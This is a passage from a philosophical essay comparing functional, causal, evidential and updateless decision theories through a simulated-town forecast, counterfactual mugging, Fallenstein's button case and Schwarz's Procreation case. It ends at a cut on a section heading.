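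MacAskill's broader point is more serious. On most accounts of computation, a physical process computes something if its states can be mapped onto the steps of the computation, and with enough freedom in the mapping, one process may compute very many things. If part of the US economy happened to match the town's procedure step by step, supposing that the procedure gave a different output would mean supposing that this part of the economy was different too. Defenders of the theory could perhaps exclude mappings that can be constructed only by first working through the whole procedure, because such mappings give no information about the output. But they would be adding this restriction to the theory, and would need to state it precisely.

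MacAskill also objects to FDT's sharp distinction between predictions and mere regularities. If a physical process that tends to produce both one-boxers and full boxes is made gradually more complicated until it becomes a predictor, at some point a tiny physical change switches FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one. Small changes can alter advice under any theory, as when a forecaster's accuracy slips below 59%, but in that case the expected values on either side of the threshold are nearly equal. In MacAskill's series, they may differ greatly. His objection would be much weaker if subjunctive dependence came in degrees, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow that errors weaken it. However, they do not explain how to measure the degree for a system that was never computing quite the same function.

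### The argument that FDT gives no verdicts

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog published on 29 June 2026, makes a broader version of these objections. A predictor in Newcomb's problem almost never runs an exact simulation of the player, but some other algorithm that usually gives the same answer. What FDT recommends therefore depends on whether that other algorithm would have answered differently in an impossible world where the player's algorithm did. The essay claims that there is no fact about this, and concludes that FDT gives no recommendation in nearly every case, including the ones its supporters use to argue for it.

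The natural repair is to use ordinary evidence. The player asks how rich she would expect to be if she learned that her algorithm takes one box, and how rich if she learned that it takes two. The essay objects that this turns FDT into an updateless form of evidential decision theory (EDT). If a gene were correlated with two-boxing and the predictor checked only for the gene, learning that she one-boxes would be evidence that she lacks the gene, so the repaired theory would recommend taking one box, which FDT was supposed to advise against. Restricting the evidence to what it reveals about other algorithms doesn't help, because the check for the gene could be an algorithm too.

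Bentham's Bulldog adds a case in which two methods of prediction never disagree. One checks for a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. The other simulates each person and makes mistakes about exactly the same people. According to the essay, FDT recommends taking two boxes against the first method and one box against the second, although both put the same money in the same boxes. In the essay's next version, both methods are in use and the money depends on whichever signal arrives first. It seems absurd that a player should care which signal that is.

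Some defenders reply that FDT would recommend taking two boxes against both the gene and the simulation, because a simulation that matches the gene in every case cannot be responding to the player's reasoning. This reply succeeds if the match is guaranteed. If the match is a coincidence among the people who have actually played, a defender can say that it would have failed had the player's procedure answered differently, since her simulation would have changed and her gene would not. The essay's case rests on the principle that only the predictions matter, not the method, which appeals mainly to people who already think only evidence counts. But the defender's answer again depends on supposing that the procedure had answered differently, and the meaning of that kind of supposition is in dispute.

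### Uncertainty, proofs and interventions

One defence starts from the fact that agents do not know their own outputs until they have computed them. While the townspeople are still debating, Pay and Keep are both open as far as they can tell, so they can ask what each would mean without knowingly describing an impossible world. People already assign probabilities to mathematical claims in this way. For instance, a test may make it very likely that a large number is prime, although the number is necessarily prime or necessarily not. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some functional decision theorists hope to define FDT by conditioning on logical sentences of this kind, but that nobody has a formal definition that works when the sentence is false.

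Even with such a definition, the defence would have two gaps. The uncertainty shrinks during the debate and may be gone before the vote. Conditioning on an uncertain fact also brings in every correlation with it, so the townspeople would again be counting the kind of correlations found in the gene and termite cases, unless they had a separate way to exclude them.

Proofs offer a way to be more selective. Suppose twins, one in a red room and one in a blue room, must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Their programs are written in two languages that differ only in swapping capital and small letters. The twin in the red room can prove that translating a program from one language to the other never changes what it does, and that swapping "red" and "blue" throughout turns a valid computation for her room into a valid one for his. She can therefore prove that he will do whatever she does,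 without first knowing what that will be. If the operator's model is a translation of the town's procedure, the townspeople can likewise prove that her forecast will match their choice. Nothing comparable links their procedure to their average age.

This is the best reply to the charge that FDT never has any content, but it doesn't resolve Schwarz's first worry. A townsperson who can prove that two programs agree may also be able to prove that hers yields Pay, and if she uses both proofs while supposing Keep, she can derive anything from the contradiction. She has to use only the proofs that connect programs, not those that settle the answer, and the boundary between them needs a definition. The online essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, which cites material its author consulted in August 2025, expresses the hope, which it describes as speculative, that the suppositions FDT needs are limited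 enough for a formal treatment to succeed, despite known limits on what proofs and programs can establish.

Defenders of FDT also argue that causal models have no firmer foundations. Pearl explains causes by interventions, but it is hard to explain what an intervention is without mentioning causes. The philosopher David Lewis appealed to the closest possible world in which the agent acts differently, but there may not always be a fact about which world that is. These are fair points, but the problem is worse for FDT. Someone unsure whether a switch controls a lamp can flip the switch, whereas nobody can make a function yield a different output to see what happens. Schwarz also denies that CDT requires considering impossible scenarios. He says that when a causal decision theorist imagines taking one box, she also imagines that her decision function yields that choice.

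In a long comment on MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski argues that much of the dispute does not require counterpossibles. He describes FDT as an umbrella term that was vague partly by design, and prefers to defend updateless decision theory. He asks that anyone who poses a decision problem also specify how agents come to be in it. For the town, that means applying the operator's rule to all her codes. Paying then gives the better average per code, and the comparison requires no impossible supposition. This is a clear way to rank codes, but the townspeople have one code and cannot exchange it, so they still need a reason to base their own vote on a fact about other codes. Demski also says that this approach does not address uncertainty about logical facts.

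By July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* had described the debate as an impasse between people unwilling to give up deeply held intuitions. The two sides are closer than that suggests on the narrower question of whether FDT gives the town any verdict, because the answer depends on how the operator makes her forecast.

### Exact copies and rough models

If the operator runs an exact copy of the voting procedure, the townspeople can prove that her forecast matches their output, and FDT clearly favours Pay. Changing the notation makes no difference, and neither does a 1% chance that she misreads the result. If she only takes a census of ages, FDT clearly favours Keep.

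Most realistic forecasts fall between a census and a copy. MacAskill gives the example of a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, which is very close to a census. A friend who has heard the townspeople argue for years uses something more like a copy. Suppose the operator has a simplified model of the town's politics that forecasts Pay for 99% of paying towns. Let t be the chance that a forecast of Pay would have changed if the procedure had yielded Keep. Suppose also that the few mistaken forecasts of Keep would have stayed the same. Pay is still worth 69.3. Keep is now worth 100 × 0.99 × (1 − t), or 99(1 − t), so Pay is better only if t is above 30%.

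| Forecast based on | t | Value of Keep | Better option under FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 100% | 0 | Pay |
| A fairly close model | 60% | 39.6 | Pay |
| A loose model | 20% | 79.2 | Keep |
| A census of ages | 0% | 99 | Keep |

The operator's record of success is the same in every row. She could learn that record by running towns and counting their votes, but the townspeople could not work out t from it. She might try to estimate t by editing the code of towns that vote to pay until they vote to keep, then checking how often her model's forecast changes too. The result would depend on which edits she made. Making the inhabitants poorer might change both the vote and the forecast, while removing one persuasive speech from the final debate might change only the vote. If her model were an exact copy of the procedure, every edit that changed the vote would also change the forecast.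 With a rough model, she would have to say which edit best represents the same procedure giving a different answer, and FDT does not yet provide a way to choose.

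## What an agent may infer from the fact that it exists

In year ten the townspeople can infer from their own existence that the operator forecast Pay. This seems about as safe as an inference can be. Yet under functional decision theory (FDT) they leave it out when they compare their options, which makes Pay the better vote. So whether they should vote Pay depends largely on whether they should use the inference in deciding or only believe it.

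Redefining "I" does not remove the evidence a person gets from existing. According to *Your existence is informative*, she must either accept that others might exist when she does not, or define herself as something that always exists, in which case she no longer knows whether she is that thing. A townsperson who means a running person by "I" learns from her existence that the operator ran the code. If she means the decision procedure, which is a mathematical function and exists whatever the operator does, she learns nothing from its existence. But she can still ask whether anyone is running it, and her experiences seem to show that someone is.

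### Programs that nobody runs

In *SUDT* (2014), Benja Fallenstein used unrun programs to defend updateless choice. She calls the person such a program would produce an "l-zombie", short for "logical philosophical zombie". Unlike an ordinary philosophical zombie, which has a working human body and brain but no experience, an l-zombie has no body, only a program that would produce the thought "I think, therefore I am" if anyone ran it. Fallenstein suspects that there are no l-zombies, since an infinite universe would probably contain every physically possible brain somewhere, but she doesn't think anyone can be sure. In the example of the town, the operator's filing cabinet is full of l-zombies.

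Unrun programs would reason exactly as we do, so our reasoning can't distinguish us from them. One response is to stop treating experience as evidence of existence, but Fallenstein finds the result unacceptable. Unless the physical world is enormous, nearly all mathematically possible people are never born or simulated, so someone who set aside her experience would have to conclude that she is almost certainly not real.

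Her solution is to ask what happens if everyone adopts the inference. The unrun programs also adopt it and reach a false conclusion, but every living person who adopts it is right. All the thoughts that anyone actually has are then correct, and she considers that enough to endorse the inference as a way of forming beliefs.

A critic in the online discussion of her proposal objected to calling the unrun programs wrong. To find out what such a program would think, we imagine running it, and in that imagined case its thought is true. The thought is false only if we combine it with the program's non-existence in the real case. The criticism seems right, and it makes the inference look even better as a guide to belief, because nobody who draws it gets a false answer. But it doesn't show that the inference is safe to act on, because a forecaster in a world full of real people may respond to what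 an unrun program would do.

### Counterfactual mugging

What an unrun program would conclude usually makes no difference, but it can in a decision problem called counterfactual mugging. In the original version, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a predictor called Omega, known to be honest, tosses a fair coin. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks someone for $100. It explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would hand over $100 on tails. Paying now gets her nothing.

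Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. Once the coin has landed, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both recommend refusing, although *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that followers of either would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand. An updateless chooser pays after seeing tails.

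Fallenstein gives a higher-stakes version in which the updateless answer is hard to accept. The coin had a one in 1,000 chance of landing heads, and it landed heads. Omega asks the chooser whether to give humanity a good future or destroy it. On tails, Omega would have done the opposite of whatever it predicted she would say on heads. A policy of answering "good future" saves humanity one time in 1,000, while answering "destroy" saves it 999 times. The updateless answer is therefore "destroy", even though the chooser knows that the coin landed heads and that Omega will do as she asks.

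So far, no one's existence depends on the coin. In 2010 Fallenstein considered a variant in which Omega tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green had it landed the other way. She argued at the time that nobody should accept Omega's offer in this case. She thought the only good reason to accept is that someone who expects such offers would want to become a person who accepts them. But everyone alive has always seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever been able to gain from becoming that person.

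She changed her mind because of programs that are never run. If the sky had turned green, none of us would exist, but Omega could still have worked out what a person raised under a blue sky would say, without running that person's program, and it would have treated the people under the green sky accordingly. If the program would have reasoned "I exist, so the sky is blue, so I can ignore the other case", the people under the green sky would have suffered. A living person reasons as the unrun program would, so the living can't ignore the green-sky case unless the program would ignore it too.

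Fallenstein keeps belief separate from decision here. Someone who answers "destroy" after seeing heads should be deeply sad, even though she is following the better policy, because she has every reason to believe that humanity is about to end.

The same loss can occur when an observation makes a possibility unlikely without excluding it. In a problem Fallenstein takes from a contributor called Psy-Kosh, Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses the same biased coin. On heads it asks all of them to choose between H and T, and on tails it asks only one of them, picked at random. Humanity survives if everyone it asks chooses the side that came up.

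Anyone Omega asks can infer that heads is about 1,000 times as likely as tails, because on tails it would almost certainly have asked someone else. If they all reason this way and answer H, humanity survives one time in 1,000, compared with 999 times in 1,000 if they all answer T. Everyone in this problem exists whatever happens, so updating can cause trouble even when the evidence is not one's own existence.

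Another argument for paying uses a symmetrical mugging. Whichever way the coin falls, Omega asks for $100 and then gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on the other side. People who pay always gain $9,900, and people who refuse always get nothing. A follower of EDT would also pay, because paying on heads is excellent evidence that she would have paid on tails, and her reward is still to come. The case therefore supports updateless choice less than it seems to, and it counts more against CDT than against updating.

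### The case for acting on what one knows

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argues that people should treat their own existence and situation as evidence and act on the resulting beliefs. Someone who can choose a policy before the coin lands should commit to paying, but someone "born into" the problem after it has landed should refuse, because the world in which it fell the other way "simply doesn't exist". DiGiovanni grants that he cannot prove wrong anyone who takes it as basic that a decision should look best from the starting probabilities, but he sees no reason to decide from a position one no longer occupies. In *Against dynamic consistency*, he applies this reasoning to claims about winning. He argues that an earlier self gains if predictors expect the later self to take one box, but that the later self, standing before the boxes, gains nothing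 by taking only one.

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (updateless decision theory) separates two reasons for behaving in an updateless way. One is that an agent who used to update has committed herself to the policy that looked best at the time. The other is that she cares about worlds that did not come about. Commitment gives the townspeople no reason to Pay, because the operator made her forecast before any of them began to think. They have a reason to Pay only if they care about what happens in possibilities they can already rule out, or accept as basic that they should choose as if they could not rule them out.

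A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay noticed that his position implies that agents who can alter themselves will mostly commit to a policy at the first opportunity and never again act on an updated view of where they are. If such updating is correct, only a tiny fraction of the reasoning in the universe would involve it. The commenter found this strange, but added that it might be acceptable if updating is right only for those who care especially about themselves, as we may happen to.

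### A button that only some choosers receive

DiGiovanni's position has a drawback, which Fallenstein illustrates with a case where the choice affects whether the chooser is there to make it. Omega puts someone into suspension in 2014 and wakes her in 2100. By then humanity has either survived or died out, with equal chances, and she cannot see which. Omega hands her a button if humanity survived and it predicted that she would press, or if humanity died out and it predicted that she would not press. Otherwise it wakes her without a button. Pressing only harms her. Suppose the harm is a loss of 1, humanity's survival is worth 1,000, and Omega's predictions are wrong 1% of the time.

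| What has happened | Probability | Her policy is to press | Her policy is not to press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived, correct prediction | 49.5% | Button, 999 | No button, 1,000 |
| Humanity survived, wrong prediction | 0.5% | No button, 1,000 | Button, 1,000 |
| Humanity died out, correct prediction | 49.5% | No button, 0 | Button, 0 |
| Humanity died out, wrong prediction | 0.5% | Button, −1 | No button, 0 |

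She wakes up in every row, but only half of the rows contain someone holding a button and wondering what to do with it. That person's existence depends on the choice.

Fallenstein compares three rules for choosing. Let P(w) be the starting probability of row w, and U(w, a) the value of that row if the policy is a. Let C(w, a) be 1 if the person who faces the choice exists in row w under policy a, and 0 if not. Each rule picks the policy with the highest score:

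- Simple updateless: the sum over all rows of P(w) × U(w, a).
- Naive Bayesian: the sum of P(w) × C(w, a) × U(w, a), divided by the sum of P(w) × C(w, a).
- Pseudo-Bayesian: the sum of P(w) × C(w, a) × U(w, a), with no division.

The naive Bayesian rule is ordinary updating, in which the chooser strikes out the rows where she has no button and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. If she presses, the remaining rows have probabilities of 0.495 and 0.005 before rescaling, so humanity survived with probability 99%, and her expected score is 0.99 × 999 + 0.01 × (−1) = 989. If she does not press, humanity survived with probability only 1%, and her expected score is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Under this rule she should therefore press, hurting herself to save humanity even though its fate was settled decades earlier.

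Under the simple updateless rule, she keeps all four rows in the calculation. Pressing scores 0.495 × 999 + 0.005 × 1,000 + 0.005 × (−1) = 499.5, and not pressing scores 0.495 × 1,000 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 500, so she does not press. The difference is 0.5 because pressing lowers her payoff by 1 if she has a button, and she has an even chance of having one.

Fallenstein designed the pseudo-Bayesian rule as a more careful way to update. The chooser treats the rows without a button as rows she doesn't care about, rather than as impossible, so they contribute nothing to the sum. Pressing then scores 494.5 and not pressing scores 5, so she still presses. Both scores are half the naive Bayesian ones, because she has a 50% chance of getting a button under either policy, so their order is unchanged. She admits that she can't affect humanity's survival, but she can affect whether she is the one holding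 the button, and she would rather be that person in a world where humanity survived.

The pattern is different in the town, because the chance that the chooser exists is 99% if the policy is Pay and 1% if it is Keep.

| Rule | Press | Don't press | Pay | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayesian | 989 | 10 | 70 | 100 |
| Pseudo-Bayesian | 494.5 | 5 | 69.3 | 1 |
| Simple updateless | 499.5 | 500 | 69.3 | 1 |

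The pseudo-Bayesian and simple updateless rules lead to the same choice about the town only because the example already assigns a value of 0 to a town that never runs. The pseudo-Bayesian rule always requires a value for not existing, and a different value could reverse the choice it leads to.

Fallenstein also mentions a repair that would exclude a world only if the chooser would be absent from it under every policy. Each row of the button case contains a button under one policy or the other, so she would keep all the rows and get the right answer. But the worlds she may ignore would then depend on which actions she lists, and adding an option she would never take could bring back a world she had ruled out. Fallenstein rejects the repair as ad hoc.

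In the button case, the updating chooser claims the kind of magical control over what a predictor has looked at that updateless reasoning is sometimes accused of giving people. The updateless chooser denies having it, because humanity has an even chance of having survived whether or not she presses. Her choice affects only whether Omega gives her the button and whether she gets hurt. One participant in the online discussion thought that, to be consistent, anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem should also press. Another replied by asking what policy one would commit to before the story began. Committing to one box leads the predictor to fill it, but committing to press doesn't change humanity's chance of survival.

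The button case has the same structure as the letter about termites, in which EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends not pressing the button, even for someone who has updated on holding it. If p is her probability that humanity survived, pressing is worth 1,000p − 1 and not pressing is worth 1,000p. So the case shows that updating goes wrong when the chooser also treats her act as evidence about humanity's survival. DiGiovanni defends that combination, so the button is a serious problem for him. It is not a problem for a causal decision theorist who updates on her existence and votes to Keep.

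### Caring less about the worlds one is not in

The pseudo-Bayesian chooser might say that she has made no mistake and doesn't care about worlds that don't contain her. A commenter on *SUDT* made a similar suggestion about counterfactual mugging. He assigned separate values to good and bad futures that the chooser would live to see and to good and bad futures in worlds she does not inhabit, then supposed that she didn't care whether futures of the second kind were good or bad. Such a person would refuse to pay the mugger without breaking any updateless rule.

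Fallenstein agreed that a decision theory starts from what people value and does not correct it, but she doubted that many people have these values. When she imagined being an unrun program that could still affect the real world, she found that she still cared what happened there. Pressing the button on these grounds would take a stranger sort of selfishness, because the chooser would have to be indifferent even to a version of herself who was identical until five seconds ago and then received no button.

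Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, raised an intermediate possibility, that someone might care about the worlds she is not in, but less than about her own. He changed the sums in counterfactual mugging to a prize of $101 and a payment of $100. A fully updateless chooser still pays, for an average gain of 50 cents, but someone who gives the other world less than about 99% of the weight of her own refuses. With Nesov's sums, she needs to give it only 1% to pay. This intermediate view seems to fit how people feel about the two offers better than either extreme does.

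The same discount does badly with the button. If the chooser gives worlds without a button 99% of the weight of worlds with one, pressing scores 499.45 and not pressing scores 495.05, so even this slight partiality makes her press. Dai also suggested that a person's values might have two parts, an updateless concern for others and a concern for herself that changes with what she observes. That version handles the button well. Her concern for humanity is the same size whichever policy she adopts, so her concern for herself decides the matter and she doesn't press. In the town, this version favours Keep if the townspeople regard their 100 or 70 as a private matter, and Pay if they care enough, as outsiders might, about whether a flourishing town exists at all.

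Dai's doubts about full updatelessness come from thinking about selfish values. *Where do selfish values come from?* describes an agent that starts out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. This agent refuses to pay the mugger, but it would want to change itself if it saw the offer coming. In the discussion below the essay, Dai gives the example of an egoist who is about to be copied. One copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist hopes this copy will choose the two units for the other, but afterwards the copy chooses the one unit for itself.

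An updateless agent avoids this conflict only because each copy cares about both copies equally. Most people would care more about themselves. Dai was unsure whether that is a mistake, and therefore unsure whether updateless choice gives the right answer to the mugger. If this kind of selfishness is reasonable, the townspeople may reasonably choose Keep.

### Whether one might be inside the forecast

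So far the townspeople have assumed that they are in the running town. An online author called eva, in *Decision Theory but also Ghosts*, thinks they should doubt this. A "ghost" in this essay is a person who exists only in someone's model of her, such as a character in a story or the agent a predictor has in mind. Neal argued that a participant who might be a conscious simulation can follow CDT and still take one box, and eva extends the argument to any model of a person, however crude. An agent who suspects she is a ghost never has to suppose that a fixed function gave a different answer, or that she can affect a past she has already observed.

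Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) develop the idea mathematically in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem thinks she is equally likely to be the real player or the predictor's simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box adds $1,000,000 to what the real player gets. If she is the real player, it costs her $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better on average by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. They suggest that she might identify with the prediction even when the predictor runs no simulation, because anything certain to act as she does should count as a copy of her.

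Suppose the town's inhabitants expect to Pay. If they are inside the forecast, a vote for Pay raises the chance of a running town from 1% to 99%, and a running town that pays is worth 70, so the vote gains 0.98 × 70 = 68.6. If they are in the running town, the vote costs 30. Under CDT they should Pay if they think the probability that they are inside the forecast is above about 30%. They might reach that figure by counting the places where someone could be having their thoughts, though how to reason from numbers of observers is disputed.

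Cooper and colleagues show that causal decision theory (CDT), combined with suitable beliefs about one's location, can often endorse the policy that looked best at the outset, but it may endorse worse policies too. In one of their examples, two prisoners are twins, and one behaves as if she ran three simulations of the other and usually copied the majority. The simulated twin does best by cooperating about 88% of the time. CDT permits this policy because an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it. For the same reason, CDT also permits never cooperating, and it permits cooperating 36% of the time, which is the worst policy available.

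The method also requires the forecast to change smoothly with the agent's policy. A predictor might instead detect an agent's probability of cooperating and react only if it exceeds some cut-off. For some problems with such jumps, no reasonable beliefs about where the agent is will always let CDT endorse the best policy.

Motives matter here too, as they did for Neal's simulated participant. A commenter pointed out to eva that a predictor could set separate rewards or punishments for the person inside the forecast. In reply, eva called this a valid complaint and suggested that coherent preferences can only be about the real world, but conceded that the argument would also have to convince that person, who believes she is real.

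The most natural objection is that a conscious person knows she does not exist only in someone's notes. The townspeople hear the debate and feel nervous about the vote. If the operator made her forecast by reading the code, nobody in that forecast heard or felt anything. The townspeople should therefore assign zero probability to being inside it, and CDT again favours Keep.

In reply, eva argues that a model of a person would reach the same conclusion by the same steps. A crude model might contain only an instruction to report rich detail whenever the person looks for it. A secret password would not prove that someone is real, because a modelled person would be just as confident of having one. eva's argument does not require ghosts to have experiences, only to believe that they do, since a real person's belief then no longer proves that she is real. Critics replied that someone can doubt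 a theory of consciousness without being able to doubt that she is having an experience. eva predicted that only 21% of the essay's readers would come to accept that they might be imaginary.

The critics are right about what to believe. Fallenstein's point about unrun programs applies here too. Everyone who actually feels nervous and concludes that she is real is correct, and a sketch that would "conclude" the same thing has no feelings or mistaken beliefs. The only part of eva's answer that still holds is that the forecast follows the townspeople's reasoning whether or not anyone inside it is having experiences. But FDT already gives that as the reason for paying, and it gives no causal reason to pay to a person who knows where she is.

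Under CDT, the probability of being a ghost matters a great deal, although eva says elsewhere in the essay that it makes no difference as long as it is above zero, because a ghost's decisions have fully real effects. A CDT town that gave itself a 1% chance of being inside the forecast would weigh an expected gain of about 0.7 against an expected loss of 29.7, and choose Keep. To choose Pay at such low odds, the townspeople would have to add up the effects of their decision everywhere it occurs, without weighting them by how likely they think they are to be in each place, as an FDT agent does.

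So doubt about where one is matters most when the operator forecasts with a conscious trial run, and in that case the townspeople would have existed however they voted.

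## Whether coming to exist counts as a gain: the Procreation case

The simulated town example assigned a value of 0 to a town that never runs, so it counted coming to exist as a gain of 70 or 100. It is easier to see how much depends on this assumption in a case with only one chooser, such as the one Schwarz calls Procreation in his 2018 critique of functional decision theory (FDT).

A woman is deciding whether to have children, knowing they would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father once faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, there is a significant probability that he would have done so and she would not exist. She values existing very highly, even in misery. So it is better for her if FDT recommends having children, and if she follows FDT, she has them.

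The father made his own decision using the theory his daughter now uses, so the two are like calculators that work out the same sum a generation apart. Unlike the operator of the town, he did not predict what she would do.

This makes the case awkward for defenders of FDT. Schwarz accepts that it can make sense to credit a theory with the effects of an agent's own dispositions. For instance, people known to follow FDT are less likely to face blackmail, and an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent would take that into account. But the daughter's disposition had no effect on her father, who chose before she had one. An engineer designing her would have no reason to make her follow FDT, since that would only make her miserable instead of happy. The main argument for FDT is that its followers end up with more utility than other people. Schwarz objects that in Procreation they have much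 worse lives than followers of causal decision theory (CDT).

### Different odds for different theories

Heighn, who defends FDT online, says in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* that the case is unfair to the theory. In Heighn's numerical version, life without children is worth $1,000,000 and life with children $100,000. The FDT agent has a 99% chance of existing if her theory recommends having children and a 1% chance if it recommends staying childless. The CDT agent takes her existence as given.

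| | Has children | Stays childless |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000 | 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 |
| CDT agent | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

Each agent picks the better option in her own row. Heighn concludes that the case consists of two problems with different odds, and that it is no fairer a test than comparing one theory's winnings in Newcomb's problem with another's in the hitchhiker case. Heighn puts the CDT agent $990,000 ahead, but the difference is $1,000,000 − $99,000 = $901,000. Subtracting the $10,000 for staying childless, the option the FDT agent rejects, would give $990,000. The error doesn't affect the argument.

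The result also depends on how strong the link between father and daughter is. Schwarz mentions only a "significant probability" that she would not exist. With Heighn's values, FDT recommends having children only if her chance of existing is below 9.9% when it recommends against them. If a miserable life were worth half as much as a happy one, the limit would be 49.5%. So Schwarz needs either a father who thought very much as she does or a misery that removes only part of the value she places on being alive. He stipulates something like the second when he says that she values even a miserable existence highly.

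It is less clear that the two agents face different odds. Suppose an FDT-following father has two daughters, one of whom follows FDT and the other CDT. He decided to have children, so both exist, and neither had a better chance of existing than her sister. The CDT daughter stays childless and has a life worth $1,000,000, while her sister has children and a life worth $100,000. The rows of the table differ because the FDT daughter's calculation includes the possibility that her father chose otherwise, and the CDT daughter's leaves it out. If the father had a 99% chance of having children, that figure belongs in both rows. The CDT daughter then averages $990,000 and the FDT daughter $99,000.

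Heighn also offers a reversed version of the case, in which the father followed CDT. Heighn says that in this version FDT agents stay childless and live happily, while CDT agents do not exist. But a CDT father who faced this choice would have had no children, whichever theory they would have followed. The reversed version works only if one assumes that the FDT agent exists without assuming the same of the CDT agent.

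### When the father shares his daughter's theory

Heighn's revised version avoids this difficulty by having the father follow whatever theory his daughter follows, so that every agent faces the same problem. FDT families have children, and their possible daughters average $99,000. CDT families mostly have none. A possible daughter in a CDT family has a 1% chance of existing, presumably because her father departed from his theory, so these daughters average $10,000.

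Of 10,000 possible daughters on each side, 9,900 FDT daughters exist and are miserable, while 100 CDT daughters exist and are happy. FDT does nearly ten times as well if we count all possible daughters, but CDT does ten times as well if we count only those who exist. The town case led to the same disagreement, and making the problem fair does not settle it.

Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim about performance to fair problems. On their account, a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that dilemma. Schwarz asks what kind of dependence they mean. If evidential dependence is enough, evidential decision theory (EDT) will often do better than FDT. If the dependence has to be causal, even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends partly on a box whose contents the agent cannot control. He thinks FDT agents get more in many fair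 problems only if dependence is defined to suit FDT. A 2022 commenter on his post complained, much as Heighn does, that the payoffs in Procreation change with the agent's theory. That is true only if we already assume that the father's choice depends on the daughter's.

In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid, an online critic of FDT, answered the charge of unfairness by arguing that FDT agents could do better if they followed CDT and stayed childless. Heighn replied that following CDT was not one of the options, since the only choice was whether to have children. But staying childless is one of the options, and in Schwarz's version a daughter who chose it would be happy.

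The argument from results is risky for omnizoid, though, because he also holds that being rational need not make an agent better off. A demon might give a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT, and that would not show that FDT is wrong. By the same reasoning, the misery of FDT agents in Procreation does not show that FDT is wrong either. His better argument is that the daughter's act harms her and, given everything already settled, benefits nobody. This is a claim about what it is wise to do in her situation. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* insists that decision theories are only about such claims, and that questions about desirable dispositions belong to some other subject. One commenter objected that this wins the argument by definition.

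### The first father

If the father faced exactly the same choice, his own existence must also have depended on whether FDT recommended having children. So he needed a father who followed FDT, and that father needed another. In January 2019 a reader of Schwarz's post traced the line back, assuming that each father's decision matches his child's. If the line begins with a man whose existence did not depend on any such decision, having children would only make him miserable, so FDT recommends that he have none, and nobody after him exists. The reader concluded that no FDT agent could face the problem.

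Another reader objected in 2022 that the case gives the daughter a reason to have children but gives her father no matching reason. Schwarz answered that he had said only that the daughter has reason to believe her father faced the same choice, not that her father did face it.

That answer works even if every decision matches perfectly. The first man in the line may have had good but misleading evidence that his own father faced the choice and followed FDT. An FDT agent decides on the evidence he has, so this man reasons exactly as his descendants will and has children. His daughter then has the same evidence about her own father, and in her case it is accurate. The story contains no contradiction, although the man's descendants exist because he was wrong about his father.

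Schwarz had already told the first reader that none of his cases were meant to be deterministic. If fathers and daughters usually but not always agree, an agent can stay childless and do well. He granted that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population than purely selfish CDT agents, but he did not think this average was the right test. He preferred to compare how well the theories do across many decision problems, however those problems came about, though he admitted he could not prove this test was better. In Procreation, he could not even see "a meaningful statistical sense" in which FDT agents do better.

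He is right about his own version, as the example of the two sisters shows. Heighn's revised version does have such a statistic, $99,000 against $10,000, but the average includes daughters who never existed and counts each of them as getting $0.

### Someone who already exists

A living person may wonder why an average of that kind should matter to her. omnizoid raises this doubt with a case much like Katsaris's self-mutilation example. In Heighn's more exact version, a nearly perfect predictor of people's behavior creates only people it predicts will cut off their own legs. Everyone prefers existing with legs to existing without them, and prefers existing without them to not existing. Cutting off one's legs benefits nobody, but FDT still recommends it, and Heighn accepts the recommendation.

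In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid replied that people make decisions only after they exist, so whatever they then do, there is no chance that they will turn out not to exist. Heighn answered in *The omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 5* that the predictor worked through the same decision procedure before creating anyone, so the decision also took place in the predictor's head.

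Omnizoid uses "decision" to mean something a person does at a certain time, while Heighn uses it to mean the output of a function. Heighn's answer fits the leg case better than it fits Procreation, where nobody computed the daughter's choice in advance and her father settled only his own choice.

One commenter asked omnizoid why he did not use the hitchhiker who is already safely in town as his example, since no one could call that case unfair. He replied that the hitchhiker acts beforehand, and so can try to be rational at that earlier time. This difference matters because nobody was ever in a position to become someone who cuts off her legs in order to be created.

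Another commenter suggested that the dispute is really about what people value. On this view, defenders of FDT care equally about every version of themselves, while their critics care only about the version they find themselves to be. Heighn disagreed, arguing that a decision theory has no values of its own and must use the agent's. Wei Dai thought the suggestion was fair but did not think it made the dispute merely verbal.

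The suggestion helps with Procreation because it separates two conditions that Schwarz's description does not distinguish. To get the FDT recommendation, the daughter needs a low value for never existing and also a reason to let that value count after her existence has ruled that outcome out. She may sincerely think that never existing would have been far worse than misery. But if she cares only about the person she now is, that opinion gives her no reason to have children, because she has existed in every outcome still open to her.

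### How bad never existing has to be

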